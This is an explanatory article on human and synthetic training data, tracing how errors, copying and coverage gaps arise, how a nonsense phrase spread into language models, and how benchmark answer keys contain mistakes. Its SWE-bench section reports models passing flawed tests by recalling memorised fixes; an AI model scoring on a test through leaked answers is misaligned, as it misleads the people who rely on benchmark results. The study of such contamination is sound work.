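# Human and Synthetic Training Data: Why Human Data Can Be Unreliable and What Only It Adds

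## Human and synthetic training data, and what makes data reliable

Training data are the examples from which an AI system learns. For a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, these are mostly text, including web pages, books, computer code, and questions with their answers. Until a few years ago, people wrote nearly all of it. Developers now also train models on text that other models produce. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM among the companies that have reported using such data or advertised their models' ability to make it. This change raises the questions of whether text deserves trust because a person wrote it, and whether people supply anything that a machine cannot.

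Human-generated data are text, labels, ratings or records that people produced without a generative model writing or choosing the content. Synthetic data are training data that a model or another program wrote, rewrote or labelled. That model or program is called the generator.

### Where people enter the training of a model

Developers train a language model in two stages. The first and by far the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Software breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its output, so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*,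 a graduate textbook, training maximises

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false sentence counts as much as a true one, and a sentence that occurs a thousand times in the collection counts a thousand times.

Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, holds billions of pages. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Before training, developers remove menus, boilerplate and duplicate pages, filter out hate speech, and give extra weight to sources they consider high quality, such as Wikipedia and books.

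People therefore shape pretraining data both as authors and as observers. Someone has to read the river gauge or sit through the council meeting before anyone can write a page about it, and the observer is often not the author. Developers also shape the data by setting the rules for what the filters let through.

Post-training is the later training that shapes a pretrained model's behaviour with examples, ratings or automatic rewards. It usually begins with examples of instructions and good answers. Natural Instructions, an early collection, held 61 tasks and 193,000 worked instances, all written by people. Developers then collect preference ratings, in which human raters, or a model that stands in for them, judge one answer to be better than another. Some developers also write principles for the model to follow. Where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in much of mathematics and programming,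 a program can mark it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a scheme in which the model produces several answers and a verifier rewards each with +1 or −1. This scheme needs no human raters, but people still write the verifier and usually the problems.

The verifier is one example of a checker, which is anything that accepts or rejects generated data. A proof checker, a program's tests, the rules of a game, a person and another model can all be checkers, but some are much more authoritative than others.

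### The main kinds of synthetic data

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to prompt a model for it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Cosmopedia, a collection of 25 billion tokens in thirty million files. Its makers prompted the model Mixtral to write textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. The facts in such text come from the prompt and from what the generator retained from its training.

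Rewritten text starts from an existing document. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used a model to rephrase web pages for FinePhrase, a set of 486 billion tokens, and mixed the result with original web data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers prompts that turn a page into cleaner prose or into questions and answers, as well as prompts that produce textbook chapters from an outline. A rewritten page takes its facts from the original, along with any mistakes the generator doesn't happen to correct, and the generator may add new ones.

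Machine labels are judgments that a model attaches to existing data. In one labelling prompt from *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the model is given the role of an expert labeller and receives an instruction with a draft answer. It is asked to return a judgment of whether the draft is correct, a "verified answer" to train on, and a short reason. "Verified" here means that a model approved the answer. A model's scores are also machine labels, although several of the developers whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed did not at first think of them as data.

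The last kind consists of attempts that passed a check. A generator makes many attempts at a problem, a checker rejects the failures, and the developer trains a model on the rest. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small example, based on a method for training models to use tools. One model writes a request asking what the weather will be in Leiden this weekend and whether an umbrella is necessary. A second model calls a forecasting tool, receives rain for Saturday and sun for Sunday, and answers from that forecast. A verifier then tests whether the call was well formed, whether it matched the request, and whether the answer agreed with the forecast. Only attempts that pass go into the training set. The forecast is simulated, so the check establishes only that the answer is consistent with the tool's output, which is enough for learning to use a forecasting tool.

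The quality of checking varies widely in practice. Kapania and colleagues interviewed 19 developers and 10 specialists in responsible AI in 2024 and found that the most common way to validate synthetic data was to look through some of it, which the developers called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One team counted data as high quality if the generator's own confidence was above 90 per cent, and the developer who described this noted that it was circular.

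### A range with two ends

The definitions of human and synthetic data describe the two ends of a range. Suppose someone writes a web page about a mountain path she walked last week. If a chatbot only corrects her spelling, the page is still essentially hers. If it rewrites the page in smoother prose, it keeps her observations but replaces her sentences. If she gives it four notes ("bridge out, detour 2 km, muddy, good views") and it returns six paragraphs, the missing bridge comes from her walk, but any wildflowers it mentions may have been invented. At the synthetic end of the range, someone who has never been there types a one-line prompt and publishes the result.

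Most large synthetic datasets are also partly human, since people wrote the prompts and very often the seed documents. People can contribute after the model does, too. For WANLI, a set of reasoning problems, a model generated the items and human annotators then filtered and relabelled them. Kapania and colleagues therefore describe a spectrum between real and synthetic data.

A single label, "human" or "AI", therefore conflates who or what wrote a text with where its content came from, although the two can vary independently. A record of both is called provenance. The reliability of the page about the path depends far more on the source of the claim about the bridge than on who or what wrote the prose.

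### Three ways data can fail

Suppose a river flooded a town overnight, and by noon there were ten reports on the web. The water in the market square was two metres deep, but the first person to report it misread a mark on a wall and wrote three. Eight others reworded that report without going to look. The tenth waded out with a measuring pole and wrote two. Nobody reported from the low quarter by the mill, where the water was deepest and the power was out.

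The simplest fault in training data is that individual items are wrong, such as a false statement or an incorrect answer to an exercise. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) argues for rejecting flawed generated problems and solutions before they are complete, because flawed pairs can make the trained model worse.

Data can also be unreliable because many items repeat an error from one source. Suppose ten reports give the depth of a flood that was two metres deep. The first writer wrongly measures three metres, eight others copy that figure, and the tenth correctly measures two. A reader who counts reports will believe the wrong figure, and a model that learns from frequency will, other things being equal, learn it too. If each person who measures is wrong one time in five, and all ten writers measured independently, at least half would be wrong in about 3 floods out of 100. When eight copy the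 first, at least nine are wrong in 20 floods out of 100. The copies are no less accurate than the original, but they add none of the evidence that eight more measurements would have. Removing duplicates helps only when the copying is recognisable, and reworded copies can pass as separate reports.

The remaining fault is that the set leaves out part of what it should cover. Even if someone corrected every figure to two metres and traced every copy to its origin, a reader would still learn nothing about the quarter by the mill, and more reports from the market square would not help.

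These faults need different checks. You can find the wrong figure by measuring with a pole and the copying by tracing where the data came from, but you can find the missing district only by comparing the data with a map of the town. A checker that examines items one at a time can catch the wrong figure but not the other two faults, because they are properties of the whole set.

All ten reports were human-generated data in the strict sense, so having a human author doesn't guarantee that data is free of these problems. Machine-generated data can have them too. If a chatbot is given the first report and asked for eight articles, the result is much the same as with the eight copyists. One developer told Kapania and colleagues about a test set that was meant to cover many social and cultural identities, but every response was about tacos because a single example that mentioned Mexican food had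 slipped into the prompts and overridden the rest. A reviewer who read only one of those responses might have found little wrong with it.

Both human and synthetic data can also have gaps in coverage. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that automated filters for toxic text can discard legitimate writing in African American English, which leaves its writers under-represented in the human data. In principle, generated text can fill such gaps. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese models, describes generating text for subjects on which Portuguese web pages were scarce or poor. But many of the developers in the interviews found that their generators depicted small groups badly, and generators are likely to be weaker on subjects that were scarce in their own training data.

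### Two positions on what people add

On one view, human data are irreplaceable. The strongest argument for this view does not require people to be accurate. A generator's output depends on its training data, its prompt and chance. If none of these contains information about an event, such as a mill flooding, the output will not either. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory: if Z is computed from Y alone, with or without added randomness, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. People can add information by observing the world, and they observe it from many different places. Generators, by contrast, tend to over-produce what was common in their training data and lose rare cases, and this loss can build up when models train repeatedly on other models' output (model collapse). People also provide some judgements that are theirs to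 make. For example, a model can predict whether two neighbours will consider a compromise fair, but only the neighbours, who must live with it, can consent to it.

The opposing view is that human data is a noisy early input that generation and checking will replace. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is its best-known statement. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They argue that imitation can make a system competent but cannot by itself take it beyond what people know, because human data does not include, for example, proofs that nobody has found. They add that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system has been used or soon will be. Human data also contains human errors. A system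 trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and people got past such ideas by experiment. Human raters also limit a system, because raters who judge an answer before anyone has tried it will mark down good ideas they fail to appreciate.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more with a program checking each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits information but not how much work a computer can save. A proof contains only information already implicit in the axioms, yet finding it can take years.

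Silver and Sutton do not advocate synthetic text, however. They expect any fixed recipe for generating data to fall behind as systems improve, and they warn that a system without contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. Sutton has since gone further. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. They want systems to learn from the world without people as intermediaries, through sensors, experiments and the results of their own actions. This seriously challenges the first view, because an automatic gauge in the market square would have worked as well as the man with the pole.

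The argument is less of a challenge to the use of human judgment. Silver and Sutton propose that users report whether a cake tasted good or a goal was met, and they expect a little of this human data to guide a lot of automatic learning. AlphaProof succeeded in mathematics, where a program can check proofs exactly. To extend the approach to health or education, they propose rewards such as resting heart rate and exam results, but these are only stand-ins for what the person wants, since a pupil can pass a Spanish exam without being able to use the language in everyday situations.

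A forecaster of AI progress needs to know which side is right in order to know what to measure. If progress depends on people, it is limited by the stock of human text and the hours of qualified experts, and doubling the number of computer chips does not double either. If generation and checking suffice, computing can produce the training data. A better model is then also a better generator, so gains can feed further gains, and the limits are chips, electricity and the quality of the checkers. Investors have already backed the second view. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put the value of Silver's new company at $5 billion, for a plan to reach superintelligence with the methods that mastered games, though this is evidence of little beyond what investors hope for. The answer may also differ from field to field, in which case a single forecast for "AI" will mislead.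 Progress could be very fast where a program can check an answer in a second, and much slower where the check is a five-year clinical trial or where the only way to find out is to ask people what they want.

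## How a nonsense phrase spread from scanned papers into language models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real laboratory technique, though it sounds like one. An electron microscope forms images with electrons instead of light, and biologists call a bacterium vegetative when it is growing and dividing rather than dormant as a spore. The word can therefore describe the cells under the microscope, but not the microscopy. Yet the phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, and several language models produce it. Ordinary mistakes are hard to trace from text to text because two writers can easily make the same one. This phrase is so odd that every appearance needs an explanation, which makes it useful for tracing how an error spreads.

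### Two mistakes that made the same phrase

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, first published in The Conversation, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) trace the phrase to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which set its text in two columns. In one of the papers, from 1959, "vegetative cell wall" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. The process that turned the scanned pages into text read straight across the page instead of down each column, joining words from different sentences. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent papers, had already proposed this origin, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn and corrected research.

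The phrase then appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Several readers had suggested the same explanation in the comments under Retraction Watch's report. It is also consistent with a correction by the publisher MDPI, which changed "vegetative electron microscopy" in one paper to "scanning electron microscopy".

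If this account is right, the phrase arose twice, through unrelated mistakes, and no language model was involved in either. The 1950s papers did not use the phrase. People wrote every word of the scanned text, but a machine put the words in the wrong order. A collection of purely human writing can therefore contain mistakes that no human author made.

### Two dozen papers and three publishers

A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in 2022, in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater. That November he commented on the paper on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published work. Magazinov searched Google Scholar for the phrase and found several more papers, most by authors in Iran. Retraction Watch counted nearly two dozen papers in February 2025, and Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 that April.

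Investigators treat a phrase like this as a sign of paper mills, businesses that manufacture research papers and sell places on the list of authors. The ibuprofen paper matched an advertisement for authorship posted in Farsi on Telegram. An automated tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, now searches 130 million articles every week for this phrase and many others.

Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases among its concerns about a group of articles. MDPI corrected its paper but did not retract it. Elsevier at first defended a paper from February 2024 whose senior author was an editor at the same journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the phrase conveyed "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and that the editor-in-chief was content with it. This explanation gave a meaning to a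 phrase that had none, which is one way a mistake can become terminology. The sample was cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup, and Magazinov was scathing about the idea that this is a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### How the phrase reached the models

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently completed them with "vegetative electron microscopy". The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were widely used at the time of the test. In one version of GPT-3.5, it was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. Ordinary pretraining would produce this, because "electron" follows "vegetative" in the badly extracted text.

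Snoswell and colleagues then compared what is known about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, the web archive, as the most likely source. They could make the comparison because OpenAI had listed Common Crawl among GPT-3's training data, as Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute explained in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Larger models memorise more rare strings, so size may explain part of the difference.

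The evidence that models then put the phrase into papers is much weaker. The phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, as it would if models were spreading it, but the 2017 and 2019 papers are older than GPT-3, and the ibuprofen paper came out before ChatGPT. Authors may have made the same Farsi error again, or a paper mill may have reused its own paragraphs. Translation or paraphrasing software could also have produced the phrase. *Incident 1044* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, says only that researchers "reportedly" traced the papers to contaminated training data.

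Removing the phrase from training data is hard because a filter that deletes every page containing it would also delete the pages that explain why it is wrong. The test with snippets works only for errors someone has already noticed, and nobody knows how many less conspicuous ones there are. Shing-hon Lau, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that he worries about the same thing happening in computer code, where a model that had learned an unnoticed security flaw could repeat it in every program it helped to write.

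### Circular reporting

The case is an example of circular reporting, in which a claim appears to have several sources but they all go back to one. In the simplest form, a later copy of the claim is cited as evidence for the original.

Eric Randall described an example in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (The New Yorker, 2014). In 2008 a seventeen-year-old student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. He had made up the name after he and his brother saw coatis on a trip to Brazil and mistook them for aardvarks. Other websites, British newspapers and a book from a university press picked up the name. Wikipedia's article eventually cited a newspaper for it, and an editor who checked the citation would have found a real article that used the name.

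The phrase in the microscopy papers could spread through a similar loop. Papers that contain it are on the web, models learn from the web, and authors use models to write papers. Each cycle would add search results for the phrase, making it look better established.

Circular reporting makes a claim look better supported, though the claim itself may not change. Recursive distortion is the error or loss of detail that builds up when each text is based on earlier texts instead of the thing described. The two often occur together but need different remedies. A reader who discovers that nine articles share one source can correct for circular reporting by counting them as one. This does not fix recursive distortion, because a reader who has only the ninth retelling of an event cannot recover what the second left out.

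Both happen in good scientific journals, without any fraud. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one biomedical claim through the literature. The claim concerned inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to many papers, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in the PubMed index that addressed this claim and mapped the 675 citations between them that bore on it. These citations formed 220,553 routes that a reader could follow from one paper to another and find support for the claim.

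So many routes came from so few papers because citations multiply. If five reviews each cite the same three experiments, and ten later papers each cite all five reviews, there are 150 routes from the later papers to those three experiments. Greenberg called this growth "amplification" when the papers that caused it had no data of their own on the claim. He also found that authors tended to leave out papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim. Later papers sometimes cited a hypothesis as fact, although nobody had tested it in the meantime. Greenberg obtained successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health under freedom-of-information law and found the same distortions there, sometimes as part of the case for funding. He studied only one claim, so his numbers show how the process works but not how common it is.

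Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud (2020) measured copying in the news on a larger scale in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, using everything that French news media published online in 2013. They grouped the articles by event, ordered each group by publication time, and used software to find passages that had appeared in an earlier article. A quarter of news stories reappeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes, which leaves no time to call a source. Only about a third of the text was original. Much of the copying was legitimate, since newspapers pay news agencies for the right to reprint their reports. The software looked for repeated wording, so it would have missed thoroughly reworded copies.

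### What happens when models do the copying

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a version of the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people whisper it down a line. A model translated each of 450 short English texts (news articles, book summaries and film scripts) into another language and back into English, and the process was repeated on the result for a hundred rounds. To measure the damage, the study broke the resulting texts into small factual statements, and a separate model judged how many of these the original supported.

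In one of the news articles, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The model repeatedly translated the article into Thai and back. After two rounds there was only one slab, but the story was otherwise almost intact. After ten, a bus was fined $50,000 in the story. After a hundred, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it and caused an explosion. The number 50,000 survived throughout, first as the value of a car, then as a fine and finally as compensation, so a reader who checked only that number would have missed the errors.

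Facts disappeared faster on some translation routes than on others. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, translated the news articles, their factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. When two models shared the translation and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the average score for factual accuracy fell to 0.054 by the tenth round, where 1 means the original supports every statement. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts, though more steadily.

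The losses also depended on temperature, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At a temperature close to zero, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then almost none. This makes sense, because without randomness, a process that returns a text unchanged once will keep doing so. At the highest temperature tested, the losses continued throughout. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning also reduced the losses.

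The experiment is best read as showing that small losses accumulate and that a text can stay fluent while losing its content. It doesn't establish that models are worse than people at copying text, because Mohamed and colleagues ran no human chains. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and today's strongest models would probably do much better, at least in the first few rounds. The test was also unrealistic, since hardly anyone translates a news story into Thai and back a hundred times.

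People lose content too. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932), English readers retold a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts". They dropped details that made no sense to them and replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones, such as canoes with boats. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues found something comparable in models. They had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text over many rounds and tracked properties such as its length, difficulty and toxicity. Texts that started with very different values often drifted towards the same ones. This convergence was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

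### Fewer facts and more variety

A simulation with Danish news comes closer to how people use these systems. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, took 104,761 articles that Danish outlets published online in 2022 and used software to group them into 9,267 news events. They replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the articles about each event with model-written versions. For each replacement, the model received one or two other outlets' articles about the same event and rewrote them in the style of the outlet whose article it was replacing. The researchers did this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout.

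They then counted names (of people, organisations and places) and numbers. For each rewrite, they calculated the share of the source's names and numbers that was missing and the share of the rewrite's that was new. For all three models, the missing share was substantially larger than the new share. Rewrites based on two articles lost a larger share than rewrites based on one. The models' articles also contained fewer names and numbers than the human articles, even though DeepSeek's were considerably longer. The researchers did not check whether the added names and numbers were correct, so some may have been invented.

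From this one would expect the news to become more uniform. By the measure that Johansen and Baumann used, it often became more varied. They turned each article into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which places texts with similar content and wording close together. The similarity of two articles with embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

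A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. For each event, the researchers averaged this value over pairs of articles and treated a lower average as greater diversity.

The average similarity among the original articles was 0.79. Many Danish outlets reprint reports from Ritzau, the national news agency, and without the articles that relied on Ritzau the average fell to 0.70. When the researchers put rewrites into the full set, the average similarity fell. In the set without Ritzau material, rewrites of a single article raised the average, while rewrites of two articles still lowered it.

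Suppose five newspapers print nearly the same agency report of a factory fire, naming the factory and its owner and giving the number of people injured and the time the fire began. If a model rewrites one of the reports in a livelier tone and leaves out the owner and the time, that report becomes less like the other four, so measured diversity rises. But someone who reads all five papers learns nothing new, and someone who reads only the rewritten report learns less than before. Now suppose each paper had sent its own reporter and the five accounts were quite different. If a model rewrote two of them, both would take on its habitual style and become more alike. In both cases the model pulls text towards its own way of writing, and whether this increases variety depends on how the other articles are written.

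The measured variety is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a set of articles. Johansen and Baumann themselves say that the gain comes mainly from style, not additional facts. Because an embedding can make a reworded copy look like a separate article, a developer who selects training data for variety in this way may keep the copy and lose detail. The rewrites could still help a model learn different ways to express the same thing, but they add no new eyewitness accounts of the fire.

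### How far the losses depend on the instructions

An obvious weakness of the Danish results is that they measure the losses from one rather loose way of rewriting. The main instruction was to write a "verbose, restructured, and expansive" version that matched the length of the original. A writer who must use more words for each point without lengthening the article has to leave something out. The model was also told to change the style, so the difference in style isn't surprising. When GPT-4o was given an alternative instruction to keep the facts, the pattern in similarity was much the same. But a newspaper that wanted every name and number preserved could have asked for that directly and checked the result with a program.

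The same criticism applies more widely to experiments in which models stand in for groups of people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed more than forty such simulations and found that the instructions often steered the models towards the result or gave away what the experiment was about. It also repeated five published studies under stricter conditions, and the reported effects frequently failed to appear. This is a reason for caution in treating a chain of chatbots as a picture of how rumours spread in a society. The criticism is less damaging to the translation experiment, because the models were told to preserve all the meaning and still lost much of it.

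So the amount of distortion can vary with models, as it does with people. Anyone would expect a court stenographer to be more accurate than a man telling a story in a pub.

### When copying corrects errors

Copying a text can also remove errors from it. Copy editors correct misspelt names, and translators notice when a sentence contradicts the one before it. Someone who knew about microscopes and had to retype one of the Iranian abstracts would probably have corrected "vegetative" to "scanning". A good language model can make many such corrections.

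Copyists base corrections like these on what they already believe, so they catch only the errors that look wrong to them. They can also change details that were right. Bartlett's readers were in effect correcting the story when they turned canoes into boats, because they expected boats. A copyist who corrects everything surprising will remove many mistakes, but also some of the most informative facts. For example, if a river that normally floods to half a metre reaches two metres, the copyist might mistake the true figure for a misprint.

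A more dependable kind of correction comes from going back to the original. A small calculation shows how much this can achieve. Suppose that one detail passes down a long line of copyists, that each has a chance e of getting it wrong, and that once it is wrong it stays wrong unless somebody looks at the original. If nobody does and e is 2 per cent, the detail has an 87 per cent chance of being wrong after a hundred copies. Now let each copyist work from the original with probability r and from the previous copy otherwise. In the long run the chance that a given copy is wrong settles at

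w = e / (e + r − er)

If one copyist in ten goes back to the original, w is about 17 per cent, and if half of them do, it is about 4 per cent. The length of the chain then hardly matters, because w depends on how many copies have been made since someone last checked the original. In practice, some originals are wrong and some copyists misread them, but even a modest amount of checking prevents most of the accumulation of errors.

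Someone who checked the digital text of the 1959 paper could have found "vegetative electron microscopy" there and taken it as confirmation. The mistake is visible only in the image of the printed page, which shows the gap between the columns. Similarly, checking a claim about muscle disease means looking at the experiments rather than the reviews that cite them.

Developers of training data who have recorded which scan each passage came from can also go back to the page images, run better software on them and replace the faulty text. This removes the error without deleting the articles that explain it. They cannot do this if their collection holds only the extracted words. They also cannot repair a rewritten news article whose source nobody recorded, because even a better model cannot recover the names that the rewrite left out.

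## Wrong answer keys and crowd workers who used chatbots

Nobody wrote the microscopy papers to train or test a language model, but developers also pay people, often specialists, to produce data for that purpose. This data can contain mistakes too, though one might reasonably expect fewer. They are easiest to find in benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare models, because many researchers look at the popular ones. Similar mistakes in a company's private training data may never be found. Every benchmark has an answer key, which determines whether a model's answer counts as right. In mathematics the key is usually a list of answers, and in programming it is a set of tests that a program must pass.

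### Mislabelled pictures and a perfect score of 94 per cent

Answer keys contained errors before crowd workers began using chatbots. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For every item, they used a model that had not been trained on that item to estimate the probability of each possible label. They also estimated how often labellers confuse each pair of labels, since a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. They then flagged the items whose given label was least probable compared with the model's top label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website that pays people small sums for small tasks, judged the flagged items, or a sample of them in the two largest test sets. Five workers saw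 each item, and it counted as mislabelled if fewer than three supported the given label.

On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs, the method flagged 5,440, and the workers rejected the labels on 2,916 of them, nearly 6 per cent of the set. The true number may be higher, because the workers did not check the unflagged pictures. But some of the rejected labels were not plain mistakes. A majority of workers preferred the model's label for only 1,428 of these pictures. For another 597, a majority said both labels fit the picture, so either was defensible.

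A key with 6 per cent wrong answers can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 60 of them. A perfect solver scores 940, or 94 per cent. A second model correctly answers 920 of the 940 questions with sound keys, but it has also learned the key's mistakes and repeats 45 of the 60. It scores 965, although it can have answered at most 935 questions correctly. In general,

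score = (1 − w)a + wm

where w is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is the share of the key's mistakes that it repeats. A perfect solver scores 1 − w, and another model beats it whenever wm is greater than (1 − w)(1 − a). If w is 6 per cent and the model gets 2 per cent of the soundly keyed questions wrong, it only has to repeat about a third of the key's mistakes.

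A model can learn such mistakes without seeing the test, because the people who labelled the training data often made the same ones. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this on the mislabelled items, where larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet, because there were too few errors. But ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled pictures had risen by 6 per cent.

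### Errors in problems by expert mathematicians

FrontierMath did not rely on the cheap labour and automatic labelling that might explain the errors in these older sets. It is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

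In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but left the decision to a human review. The corrected version came out a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent in total.

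Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Grading considers only the final answer, so a small error is enough to spoil a problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records examples from January 2026. One published problem was misstated, and several models had correctly answered the problem as printed. Another had a faulty grading program, and five versions of OpenAI's models turned out to have solved the problem.

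Such errors survive because checking a problem thoroughly can take nearly as long as solving it. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a second-hand account by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that earlier human reviews found about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used a language model to look for mistakes in published AI papers, gives a similar explanation: peer reviewers have too much work to catch every subtle error.

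Scores rose for all models after the correction, so the old key had understated what they could do, but their ranking stayed much the same. The size of the effect is less clear. Digital Applied puts GPT-5.5 at about 35 per cent on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5 per cent after it. But Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in that tier and removed 7. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 before and then solved all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen only to about 70 per cent, so different settings or chance probably contributed to the reported gain.

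### Tests that reject working programs

When the answer key for a programming task is faulty, the reason is often that its tests require something the task never mentioned. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real software projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and tests based on the original developers' fix determine whether it has succeeded. In 2024 OpenAI hired engineers to remove bad tasks. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

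Many bad tasks got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests also cover two more that the original developers had repaired at the same time.

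The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16 per cent of the full 500. The real share could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362. It could easily miss tests that are too weak, because weak tests let bad programs pass and the sample excluded tasks that o3 always passed.

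A model can pass an unfair test if it has learned the answer in training. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter had been added to the software around version 4.1. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Such models gain marks the same way as the second model in the worked example, by having learned the answer key's peculiarities.

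OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. The other, in which five experienced engineers reviewed each task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

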